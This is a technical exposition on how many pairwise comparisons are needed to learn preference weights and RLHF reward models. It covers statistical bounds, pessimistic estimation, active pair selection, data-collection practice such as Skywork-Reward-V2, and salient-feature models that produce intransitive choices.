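The example also shows why learning ten weights may take 24,000 comparisons. All ten features can differ by 1 at once, so if the largest utility gap is 1, the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal, each is 0.1. A typical utility gap is then about 0.13, and raters pick the better item about 53% of the time, so their choices are mostly noise. An error of 0.1 in the weight vector is still almost a third of the vector's length, 0.32.

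Suppose the weights are five times as large, so that b = 5. The large-sample figure for a plain error of 0.1 rises only from 24,000 to about 27,000, although that error is now 6% of the weights' length. The bound rises from 63 million to more than 55 billion.

### What a planner can use

Someone planning a study can rely on these results to estimate how the number of comparisons scales. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed, and halving the error quadruples them. Raising the confidence level adds few comparisons. Choosing items that differ in every direction of interest can matter more than collecting more comparisons. If one of the ten features in the example ranged only from 0 to 0.1, the large-sample figure would rise from 24,000 to about 260,000 comparisons, nearly all of them needed to estimate that one feature's weight.

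Part of that increase comes from the feature's units, because a feature with a smaller range has less effect on utility for any given weight. Rescaling the feature to run from 0 to 1 would remove that part. E doesn't depend on units, so it is the better target when the aim is to predict choices, as long as later choices involve similar pairs.

The theorems are much less useful for setting a budget. Zhu and colleagues leave their constant unspecified, and the explicit constants of Bower and Balzano give 63 million comparisons where about 40,000 would be enough. A planner would do better to run a pilot study, fit the weights and compute their standard errors from the curvature at the estimate. Standard errors fall as 1/√m, so the planner can then extrapolate to the number of comparisons needed. This still assumes that raters follow the model.

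The bound also assumes fixed features. For reward models whose features change during training, Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward function curves as its parameters change and does not shrink with more comparisons. The true parameters still minimize the expected loss, so the extra term isn't evidence that training converges on the wrong reward.

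### Putting items in order

We often care less about the weights than about which items are better. If the plain error in the weights is ε and no feature vector is longer than M, then each item's estimated utility is off by at most εM. Two items whose utilities differ by α can be ranked in the wrong order only if their errors add up to at least α. A plain error of at most α/(2M) therefore keeps every pair whose utilities differ by more than α in the right order.

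From this, Bower and Balzano derive a bound for rankings (Corollary 1.3). Let α be the k-th smallest utility gap among all pairs of items. With enough comparisons, the estimated ranking reverses at most k − 1 pairs, and the number of comparisons that suffices grows as 1/α². The same rate holds if raters compare the same two items repeatedly. A small gap α moves the choice probability only about α/4 away from one half, so a gap half as large takes four times as many choices to detect.

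Exact rankings therefore require a very large number of comparisons. If 100 items have utilities scattered at random over an interval of length 1, the closest two are typically about 0.0001 apart. Ordering them correctly takes about a million times as many comparisons as ordering two items that are 0.1 apart. Allowing a few reversals among near ties, which rarely matter, makes most of these comparisons unnecessary.

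The constants in the bound are again very conservative. In the ten-feature example, feature vectors can be as long as 3.2, so ordering all pairs with gaps of at least 0.1 requires a plain error of about 0.016. Under the explicit bound, this takes about 2.5 billion comparisons. Under the large-sample approximation, about 11,000 comparisons give a 95% chance of correctly ordering a typical pair with a gap of 0.1. The larger figure is for ordering all such pairs correctly at once, not just a typical one, but that explains only part of the difference.

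### Accurate on the data, wrong in use

In RLHF, the fitted reward may favor answers that raters hardly ever compared. In Theorem 3.9, Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the fitted reward leads to a bad choice however many comparisons there are. The case has four possible answers to a prompt and two features, plus a third that is zero for every answer. We can think of the first two features as an invented citation, with a true weight of −1, and a friendly opening, with a true weight of 0.1.

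| Answer | Invented citation | Friendly opening | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the m comparisons, m − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. Both A and B contain an invented citation, so only the comparison of B and C provides information about the weight on invented citations. The rater should prefer C, but will pick B with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If the rater picks B, the estimated weight is positive (unless the other comparisons come out very strangely), and A gets a higher estimated reward than D. The greedy choice, the answer with the highest estimated reward, is then A instead of D, which loses 1.0 in true reward.

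For large m, the expected loss is therefore about 0.27. The theorem guarantees a loss of at least 0.1 for every m above 1. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because the additional comparisons are all between A and B.

This is consistent with the guarantee for E. The weight on invented citations affects only one of the m comparisons, so even an error of 2 in that weight adds only 4/m to E², or 0.0004 with 10,000 comparisons. The fitted weights predict the compared pairs almost perfectly, but the weight on invented citations is wrong, and the choice between A and D depends entirely on it.

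The data lack coverage, meaning they vary too little along the directions that matter for later decisions. The simplest remedy is to choose better pairs. If raters compared B and C 11 times instead of once, the chance that most of those choices favored B would fall from 27% to about 5%. As a general rule, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover worst.

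### Pessimism

When it is too late to collect more data, we can take the uncertainty into account. Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic estimator, which doesn't rely on a single set of weights. It considers all weights within some distance f of the maximum likelihood estimate, measured by their effect on the utility gaps of the compared pairs, as in E. For each answer, it finds the lowest reward that any of these weights would give, and it then chooses the answer whose lowest reward is highest. Writing S for the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the comparisons, φ for an answer's features and v for those of a reference answer, the pessimistic score is

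ŵ · (φ − v) − f √[(φ − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ − v)]

The subtracted term penalizes poor coverage. It is large when an answer differs from the reference in a direction that the comparisons rarely covered. The reference matters because comparisons provide information only about differences between answers. Without one, an answer could get a large penalty for a feature that all the answers share. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

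In the four-answer example, suppose C is the reference, there are 10,000 comparisons, and f = 0.05. The weight on invented citations affects only one comparison in 10,000, so it can move by 5 while the weights as a whole stay within f of the estimate. Even if its estimate were 2, the lowest reward for A would be about −2.9. The weight on friendly openings can move by only 0.05, so if its estimate is 0.1, the lowest reward for D is about 0.05. C scores zero, so the pessimistic choice is D, which is correct.

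In general, the loss from the pessimistic choice is at most of order

Λ √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² m)]

where Λ is the square root in the score above, calculated for the best answers and averaged over prompts before taking the root. Λ is about 1 for D, because nearly every comparison varies the friendly opening. The raters never saw D itself, but that doesn't matter, since the features of the answers they did see cover the difference between D and C.

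Pessimism does not make up for missing information about good answers. Suppose raters liked invented citations, with a weight of +1. A would then be the best answer, with a reward of 1.1, but the pessimistic choice would still be D. The guarantee would be useless for comparing D with A, because Λ for A is about √m, which cancels the benefit of more comparisons. The theorem still guarantees that the choice is nearly as good as any alternative that the data cover well.

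No other method can do much better in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues prove this using d/3 prompts with three answers each. On every prompt, two answers are close to tied for best, and raters seldom see one of them. That answer is slightly better or slightly worse than its rival, independently for each prompt. Any method must pick the worse of the two on some prompts, which leads to a loss of at least order Λ√(d/m). Doubling Λ therefore has the same effect on this bound as discarding three quarters of the comparisons.

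With a neural network, the pessimistic score is generally too hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the original language model has a similar effect, because it keeps the trained model close to answers that the data are likely to cover.

### When a greedy choice is enough

More recent work supports the idea that this penalty can replace explicit pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a model trained to maximize reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. A larger η means a weaker penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the paper assumes, the optimal model makes no answer more than e^η times as likely as it was originally.

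They prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, developers can simply use the maximum likelihood reward as it stands. The result comes within ε of the best achievable value of the penalized objective, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 6η e^(2η+1) × K log(N/δ) / ε

N is the number of candidate reward functions, and K measures how poorly the data cover the pairs of answers that the original model would produce.

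The number of comparisons grows as 1/ε here, rather than as 1/ε² in the guarantee for pessimistic choice without a penalty. Without a penalty, a tiny error in the rewards can make a greedy choice switch answers, so the loss can be as large as the error. With the penalty, the answer probabilities change smoothly with the rewards, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error.

The limit on rewards keeps b at 1 or below, but the guarantee now depends exponentially on η. The factor 6η e^(2η+1) is about 120 at η = 1 and about 1.8 million at η = 5, so the guarantee weakens rapidly as developers relax the penalty.

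The result also doesn't justify the greedy choice in the four-answer example. Raters never compared D with anything, so K is infinite if the original model ever gives D. If the original model never gives D, the penalized model can't either. Wu and colleagues' result requires the comparisons to cover every answer the original model might give, while pessimism requires them to cover only the features of the best answers.

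They also simulated a system that had six possible answers per prompt and kept collecting comparisons as it learned, with η = 1. Greedy choice accumulated only slightly more loss than methods that deliberately tried uncertain answers.

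## How much feedback do reward models use in practice?

Reducing the typical error in a utility gap to 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons per feature, according to the large-sample formula. At that rate, a network with thousands of features would need far more comparisons than early RLHF projects collected. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used about 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected roughly 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*. For InstructGPT, raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total, although pairs from a ranking carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

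Later collections are often larger, but AI models produced many of the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a public set of 700,000 pairs merged from eight sources and a private set of 2.4 million pairs used to train the InternLM2 reward models. Their own collection has 40 million pairs, and they believe it was the largest curated collection at the time.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

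The 40 million pairs come from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% contain prompts or answers that AI models wrote. Many of the original labels were unreliable, so Skywork AI aimed to check them with as little human work as possible.

In the first stage, people verified a small "gold" set. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final judgment themselves. Language models then labeled more pairs, using prompts that included similar examples from the gold set. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong, and repeated the cycle eight times. In the second stage, which involved no people, reward models from the first stage checked the remaining tens of millions of labels, and language models judged many of the disputed cases. The team kept 26 million pairs and used them to train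 eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

Fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final set, went through full human verification, and the true number may be much lower. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, those labels would cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

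To compare ways of labeling, the team relabeled the gold set by four methods and counted how often each agreed with the original human labels:

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison in the last row favors guided AI, because the original labelers had used AI tools too and the gold examples show the AI how those annotators applied their guidelines. The row therefore doesn't show that guided AI judges better than people do. A fairer test is agreement with people on separate held-out comparisons, where the best reward model tested scored 81% and GPT-4o scored 74%.

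The team also measured how much each kind of human work improved a reward model whose average benchmark score was 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points. The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants, raised it to 3.2, so careful checking improved the model more than human labeling alone.

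### Gains from more comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size by about 1.8 points.

If the d/n rate held, the gain from each doubling would shrink. Fitted weights reverse a pair only if its true utility gap is smaller than the error E. The share of such pairs shrinks in proportion to E, and so does the accuracy lost per reversal, because raters are almost evenly split on near ties. The total accuracy lost is therefore proportional to E², so both the loss and the gain from the next doubling should halve each time. The figure of 1.1 points is an average over three doublings, so it doesn't show whether the gains were shrinking.

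Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, covered a much wider range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They replaced the human raters with a reward model with 70 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true rewards. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on its choices. They then had each small model pick the best of N answers to new prompts, for N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward achieved at any N.

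This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons M, roughly in line with √(log M). Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%, and the last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000, raises it by less than 3%. The pattern also held when the simulated rater chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, although this randomness changed about a third of the labels.

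The researchers derive this rate from a model without features, in which every answer's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. At best, then, we can pick the best of 2M random draws, which is typically about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. Their full bound on the gain in reward is

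gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the limit on how far the trained model may move from the original one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. p is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. If K is much smaller than log(pM), a looser limit would allow more improvement. If K is much larger, the developer risks training the model to exploit errors in the reward model.

These results don't look like the d/n rate, but that rate describes the error in utility gaps, not the reward after training. If features are fixed, the reward after training should approach a ceiling, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√M for a greedy choice or as 1/M under a Kullback–Leibler penalty. Aouad and colleagues compared √(log M), log M, √M and M, none of which has a ceiling. For the smallest model, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation and log M for 99.0%, which is too close to tell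 the two apart with much confidence. √M accounted for 80% and M for 57%. If the measurements lay exactly on the √(log M) curve, a ceiling with a 1/√M shortfall would account for about 89% of the variation and one with a 1/M shortfall for about 69%. The measurements therefore show little sign of the leveling off that the fixed-feature theory predicts.

One reason may be that the number of prompts grew along with the number of comparisons. The smallest data set had 300 comparisons for each of two prompts, and the largest had 300 for each of 1,000. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from covering new subjects rather than from estimating the same weights more precisely. The features also changed during training.

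More data helped the Skywork models only after curation. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial set brought almost no improvement, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. In the theory, every comparison is an honest choice by the same kind of rater. Mislabeled pairs violate that assumption, and collecting more of them doesn't average out the errors if they are systematic. Liu and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' finding that more data improves reward models on objective questions but not on subjective ones.

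### A last layer with 2,048 features

We can apply the d/n rate directly to a case in Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. They turned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, into a reward model. Its last layer receives 2,048 activations, and one of their data sets, rm-static, has about 76,300 human comparisons. If the features are fixed and choices are close to even,

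E² ≈ 4 × 2,048 / 76,300 ≈ 0.107

and E is about 0.33. An error of that size turns an even choice into a predicted 58% preference for one answer. Bringing E down to 0.1 would take about 819,000 comparisons, or 11 times the data set.

Yao and colleagues also froze the network and fitted only the last layer to much smaller samples, including ones with 800 and 3,200 comparisons. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 weights, we can normally find weights that correctly predict every choice in the sample, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The same is usually true with 3,200 comparisons. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that even random labels can usually be fitted perfectly when there are fewer than twice as many examples as weights.

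The researchers therefore added a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A weight stays at zero unless changing it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty, so the method drops most features. The penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3%. When they trained the whole network on rm-static, the improvement was 0.9%.

The penalty helps if only a few features matter to raters. When k of the d weights are nonzero, the best possible rate for E² improves from d/m to

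k log(d/k) / m

where m is again the number of comparisons. The factor k is the cost of estimating the nonzero weights, and the logarithm is the cost of finding out which ones they are. On rm-static, the method kept about 4.5% of the weights with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200, or roughly 92 and 154 weights. For k = 154, k log(d/k) is about 400, a fifth of 2,048. The constants in the two rates differ, so this doesn't mean that exactly a fifth of the comparisons would be enough.

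The researchers weakened the penalty as the sample grew, which lets more weights become nonzero. We therefore also can't conclude from these counts that raters care about 154 things.

The effective dimension can be small even if every weight is nonzero. Answers to the same prompt may differ a lot along some directions of feature space and hardly at all along most others. Suppose we penalize the squared weights instead of their absolute values. If λᵢ is the curvature of the average loss in direction i and τ is the strength of the penalty, the effective dimension is

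d_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

A direction counts as almost one full dimension if λᵢ is far above τ, and as almost none if λᵢ is far below τ. If λᵢ falls as 1/i² over 2,048 directions and τ is 0.0001, the effective dimension is about 150. With 76,300 comparisons, the random part of E would then be at most about 0.09, instead of 0.33.

In exchange, the estimate leaves out most of what raters care about in directions where the data vary little. This hardly affects predictions for pairs similar to those in the data, but it doesn't solve the coverage problem.

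### Choosing which pairs to ask about

We can get more from the same number of labels by choosing informative pairs. Zhu and colleagues' rule is to ask about the pair whose feature difference z the earlier comparisons cover least. With S again the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over those comparisons, this is the pair with the largest value of

zᵀ S⁻¹ z

Suppose 90% of randomly drawn pairs differ by one unit in accuracy alone and 10% differ by one unit in warmth alone. An accuracy pair then scores 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a warmth pair scores 1/0.1, or 10. The rule therefore selects warmth pairs until the two are balanced. If each weight needs 400 comparisons, random sampling would take 4,000 comparisons to include 400 warmth pairs, while the rule would take 800.

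The score has no such simple formula for a neural network that is still learning its features. Wu and colleagues use a more general measure, based on the two candidate preference models whose predictions differ most on a new pair, relative to how much they differed on the earlier pairs. Searching over all candidates is impractical for a large network, so engineers train several predictors and look at where their predictions differ.

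Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter language model. They attached 100 small predictors to one reward model. The language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, which form 120 pairs, and they collected feedback on the pair whose predicted choice probability varied most across the predictors. When the task was to classify a comment's sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

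Unlike the coverage score, this rule skips a pair if all 100 predictors give each answer a 50% chance of winning, because the outcome, though unpredictable, would teach us little. It also skips pairs with a large but uncertain utility gap if every predictor gives the same answer a high chance of winning.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched an ordinary RLHF system that had used 200,000. Earlier active methods had needed two to five times fewer labels than their baselines. The tenfold saving isn't all due to how the system chose pairs, because a version that chose them at random also did much better than the ordinary system. Both versions differed from the ordinary system in two other ways. They kept collecting comparisons on answers from the model as it improved, while the ordinary system used only answers from the original model. They also had a small change to the training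 signal that stopped performance from collapsing.

Asghari and colleagues project that one million actively chosen labels would match a billion ordinary ones. The projection extends the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment, so it is a guess about a range nobody has tested. The "human" choices also came from a reward model, which follows the Bradley–Terry model by construction. Real raters may be less consistent on the pairs that an active-learning system tends to select.

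Choosing pairs actively may also avoid the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found. They derived their bound for pairs picked without any knowledge of the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work.

A question can also be informative but useless, for example if it settles which of two bad answers is worse. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, direct questions toward the reward differences that matter most for improving the language model. They prove that the total loss over T questions grows no faster than T raised to a power between ½ and 1, so the average loss per question goes to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that the total grows no faster than log T if the system compares an answer from its current best model with one from the original model. Like their guarantee for a fixed set of comparisons,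 this bound contains an exponential factor, while Li and Yan's does not.

### More comparisons or more raters?

If we want a reward model to represent a whole population, 10,000 comparisons from 20 people are worth less than 10,000 comparisons from 10,000 people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound that separates the two numbers. Suppose we draw h raters at random from the population, and each makes n comparisons. For a given reward model, the average loss on these data differs from the average loss over the population by at most

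(1/3h) × [g + √(g² + 18gh(V₁/n + V₂))], where g = log(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss here is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. V₁ is the variance of the loss from one comparison to the next for the same rater, averaged over raters, and V₂ is the variance of the average loss from one rater to another. More comparisons per rater reduce only the V₁ term. The V₂ term shrinks only with more raters.

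Suppose V₁ is 0.04, V₂ is 0.01 and we want 90% confidence. The bound then gives:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Largest difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.124 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.124 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 20 raters, collecting more than 500 comparisons from each brings almost no benefit. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater. This is often impractical because raters need training, but collecting ten comparisons from each of 1,000 people achieves most of the improvement.

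A second version of the bound covers the reward model that fits the data best. It has the same form, but g also includes the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different reward models under consideration. A more flexible model therefore needs more raters as well as more comparisons.

InstructGPT had about 40 contractors and Skywork fewer than 20 annotators, so the number of raters may have limited both projects more than the number of labels did. Skywork's annotators followed detailed written guidelines, which should make V₂ small. However, the bound assumes that the annotators are a random sample of users, and the guidelines don't make them one. Hiring more people to follow the guidelines won't help if users would reject those guidelines.

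Barreto and colleagues tested their reward model on simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer. The model learned features shared by all raters and separate weights for each rater. Its predictions for new raters improved as the number of training raters grew. With the shared features frozen, about 30 comparisons were enough to fit a new rater's weights on 32 features reasonably well. That is far fewer than the formula's 400 comparisons per feature, but these raters made no random errors, and predicting which answer they prefer doesn't require knowing the size of the utility gap.

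### How much have AI labels replaced people?

AI models now do most of the labeling in open research, but much of the information behind the labels still comes from people. The simulated rater in Asghari and colleagues' experiment was a reward model trained on real human feedback, and the Skywork team found that AI labeling without human guidance improved its reward model by only 0.1 points. Often, a few people now label the examples that train or guide an AI judge, which labels the rest. Any systematic error in those examples, or in how the judge generalizes from them, can spread to millions of pairs.

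Some tasks have automatically checkable rewards and need no comparisons, because a program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution or run tests on code. The 2026 survey by Liu, Shi and Sun covers AI feedback and checkable rewards as extensions of RLHF, but still describes a reward model trained on human comparisons as the standard approach.

The Skywork data give a rough idea of how widely such checks could be used. Coding accounts for about 33% of the prompts and mathematics for 7.5%, so at most about 40% are in the two areas where automatic checks work best, and many coding questions have no tests to run. About a quarter of the pairs are subjective, with no correct answer to check against. On subjective pairs, AI alone agreed with the gold labels only 63% of the time, though this was with models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

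The leading AI companies disclose little about their preference data, so outsiders can't say what share of their labels still came from people in late 2026.

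## How can one fixed set of weights produce circular choices?

The sample-size results so far assume that raters weigh every feature in every comparison. Such raters can't choose in cycles, because the utility gaps around any loop of items add up to zero. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the field, Cattelan notes that people's choices can be systematically intransitive when items have several aspects and a different one prevails in each comparison. Bower and Balzano's salient-feature model formalizes this idea by keeping the weights fixed and letting the features that raters use depend on the pair.

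### The salient-feature model

The model starts with a known feature vector for each item and one unknown vector of weights, w. It adds a selection function τ, also known, which gives the set of features that raters use for each pair. Raters then choose by the logistic rule, using only those features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σₖ wₖ (Aₖ − Bₖ) ), summed over the features k in τ(A, B)

If τ always returns all d features, this is the all-features model.

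Bower and Balzano also assume a true ranking, which sorts items by their full utility w · x, using every feature. People would produce this ranking if they could rank all the items at once. Their pairwise choices distort it because they ignore some features when they see only two items. But the same w determines both the choices and the true ranking, so a statistician can estimate w from the choices and then compute the ranking.

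Pairwise comparisons alone can't test this assumption. Raters with the same weights and the same selective attention, but no overall ranking in mind, would make the same choices. Evidence for the true ranking has to come from other data, such as people's rankings of many items together.

Bower and Balzano's main selection function is top-t selection. For each feature, take the two items' values a and b, with mean μ = (a + b)/2, and compute the variance

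((a − μ)² + (b − μ)²) / 2 = (a − b)² / 4

Top-t selection keeps the t features with the largest variances, which are those on which the items differ most. The idea that people judge by the features that best distinguish the options comes from social science. Bower and Balzano cite, among other work, *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a survey of choice research by Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006).

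Top-t selection simplifies the psychology behind it, because it always keeps exactly t features, whereas Bower and Balzano expect people to consider every feature when nothing stands out. They also extend the model to rankings of several items, using one set of selected features for the whole group. If t stayed the same for larger groups, even a ranking of all the items would use only t features, contrary to the assumption about the true ranking. To be consistent, t would have to grow with the size of the group.

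### A cycle with three answers

Suppose three AI answers have these scores for accuracy, brevity and warmth:

- A = (3, 2, 0)
- B = (0, 3, 2)
- C = (2, 0, 3)

The weights are (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), and raters use top-1 selection, so one feature decides each comparison.

| Comparison | Feature differences | Feature used | Gap on that feature | First answer wins | Gap on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
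| A against B | (3, −1, −2) | accuracy | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 82% | 0.5 |
| B against C | (−2, 3, −1) | brevity | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 77% | −0.1 |
| C against A | (−1, −2, 3) | warmth | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 71% | −0.4 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by clear majorities. The all-features utilities are 2.3 for A, 1.8 for B and 1.9 for C, so the true order is A, C, B, and two of the three majorities contradict it. C beats A because of warmth, which has the smallest of the three weights. Top-1 selection depends only on how much the answers differ, so an unimportant feature can decide a comparison if the answers differ enough on it.

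The gaps on all features necessarily add up to zero, but those on the selected features add up to 3.6 because each comparison includes the winner's largest advantage and omits its two smaller disadvantages.

The cycle remains but is weaker if raters use two features. A then beats B 71% of the time, B beats C 55%, and C beats A 52%. The cycle disappears if they use all three features.

Top-t selection needs at least three features to produce a cycle. Suppose there are only two, both with positive weights, and raters use the one that differs more. If a weight is negative, we can reverse the sign of that feature first. The larger difference determines both the choice and the sign of the sum of the two differences, so the item with the larger sum of features always wins the majority. Sums can't form a cycle, so the majorities can't either. The majorities can still contradict the true ranking,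 because the sum ignores how large the weights are.

### The choice of units

In the all-features model, units don't matter. Doubling every warmth score and halving the warmth weight leaves all the utilities the same. Under top-1 selection, the same change alters which features raters use. Answers A, B and C become (3, 2, 0), (0, 3, 4) and (2, 0, 6), with weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.15). A and B now differ most in warmth, so B beats A 65% of the time. B still beats C and C still beats A, so the majorities no longer form a cycle. They give the order B, C, A, the reverse of the true one.

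Bower and Balzano therefore standardize each feature when they work with real data, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, top-t selection might just pick the features with the largest numbers. Standardizing is a convention, though, and people may notice a typical spread in warmth more or less than a typical spread in accuracy.

Top-t selection is also harder to justify when the features are a language model's activations. Rotating the feature space and the weights together doesn't change any all-features utility, but it does change the individual coordinates, and so which ones top-t selects. Top-t selection makes sense only if the coordinates correspond to things that raters notice.

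### Why the loss stays convex

Bower and Balzano's model allows cycles, but its loss is still that of ordinary logistic regression. The inputs are the feature differences with the unselected entries set to zero, which in the example are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The selection depends on the items and not on w, so these inputs stay fixed while the computer searches for the best weights, and the loss is convex as before.

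This looks inconsistent with a theorem in Makhijani and Ugander's *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018). In the models they consider, each item has its own unknown parameters, and a function f turns the parameters of two items into a choice probability. They prove that if the logarithm of f is concave, which would make the loss convex, the model can't produce cycles.

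Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 77% and C beats A 71%. Then log f cannot be concave, where f is the probability that the first item in a pair wins. Let M be the average of the three items' parameters. Averaging the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) gives (M, M), because each item appears once in each position. If log f were concave, f(M, M) would be at least the geometric mean of the three probabilities, which is just over 76%. But f(M, M) must be 50%, because it compares two identical items.

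The salient-feature model avoids the contradiction because its items have no unknown parameters. The loss is not convex in the items' features, but those features are fixed, so the loss only has to be convex in the shared weights.

This convenience depends on knowing both the features and the selection function. If t is unknown, a researcher can solve a separate convex problem for each value of t and see which solution best predicts held-out data. An unrestricted selection function would be much harder to learn. With ten features, each pair has 1,023 possible nonempty feature sets, and a researcher who could pick a set for each pair after seeing the choices could explain almost any pattern. Bower and Balzano leave to future work the problem of learning the selection function and the features together.

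The loss can also be convex without known features. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) estimate the log-odds of every pair of items directly, instead of deriving them from parameters of the items. The loss is convex in these log-odds, and cycles are possible. Because 100 items have 4,950 log-odds to estimate, Lee and Chen limit the nuclear norm of the log-odds matrix (the sum of its singular values). This favors matrices with a simple structure and lets the method predict the results of pairs that nobody has compared.

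### What the three comparisons identify

Selective attention can also make weights easier to identify. The spanning condition for identifiable weights now applies only to the differences on the selected features. The three inputs in the example point along three separate axes, so they identify all three weights. If the observed shares are 82%, 77% and 71%, converting each share back into a utility gap and dividing by 3 gives weights of about 0.51, 0.40 and 0.30. These weights put the answers in the true order, A, C, B, even though the choices form a cycle.

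In the all-features model, the same three pairs identify only two directions. Each answer's features add up to 5, so adding the same number to all three weights raises every utility equally and changes no choice. For example, weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1, 0) fit equally well. No other set of three answers could identify more than two directions, because comparisons among n items give at most n − 1 independent directions.

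With selection and unlimited data, comparisons can in principle identify as many weights as there are pairs of items. When data is limited, selection can increase the number of comparisons needed, because each choice may provide information about only a few weights.

### Simulated violations

The three-answer example was built to produce a cycle. To see how common violations are without such a design, Bower and Balzano drew ten features for each of 100 items, and one set of weights, at random from normal distributions centered on zero. They calculated the choice probability for every pair under top-t selection, for each t from 1 to 10, and repeated the procedure ten times. Because they used exact probabilities rather than sampled choices, any violation comes from the model and not from chance in a rater's choices.

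They then took every ordered triple in which the first item beats the second and the second beats the third more than half the time, and counted how many violated weak, moderate and strong transitivity. All three rates generally fell as t rose, reaching zero at t = 10, where the model uses every feature. The rates varied so little across the ten draws that the error bars were smaller than the markers on the graph.

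This way of counting gives cycles extra weight, because three items in a cycle count as three ordered triples, one for each starting item, while three items without a cycle count as one. If 10% of all sets of three items formed cycles, the rate of weak violations would be 25%. If every majority were decided by a coin flip, the rate would be about 50%.

Bower and Balzano also counted the pairs in which the majority contradicts the true ranking. We can estimate this share without repeating the simulation. Suppose the selected features account for a share s of a pair's total squared difference. For randomly drawn weights, the selected gap and the full gap then have opposite signs with probability

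arccos(√s) / π

With ten normally distributed features, the largest difference accounts for 38% of the total squared difference on average, so about 29% of majorities contradict the true ranking under top-1 selection. The share of contradictory majorities falls to about 17% for t = 3, 10% for t = 5 and 1% for t = 9, so raters who ignore half the features would still usually favor the better item.

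These figures depend on the random design. If one feature varied much more than the others and had a large weight, top-1 selection would rarely contradict the true ranking. The model produces violations in the simulation without special tuning, but testing whether people choose this way requires human data.

### Elimination by aspects

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed an earlier model of selective attention, elimination by aspects, in 1972. In this model, people pick one aspect, discard the options that lack it, and repeat until one option is left. An introduction on BehavioralEconomics.com, *Elimination by aspects*, gives the example of a traveler who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars and then those too far from the beach.

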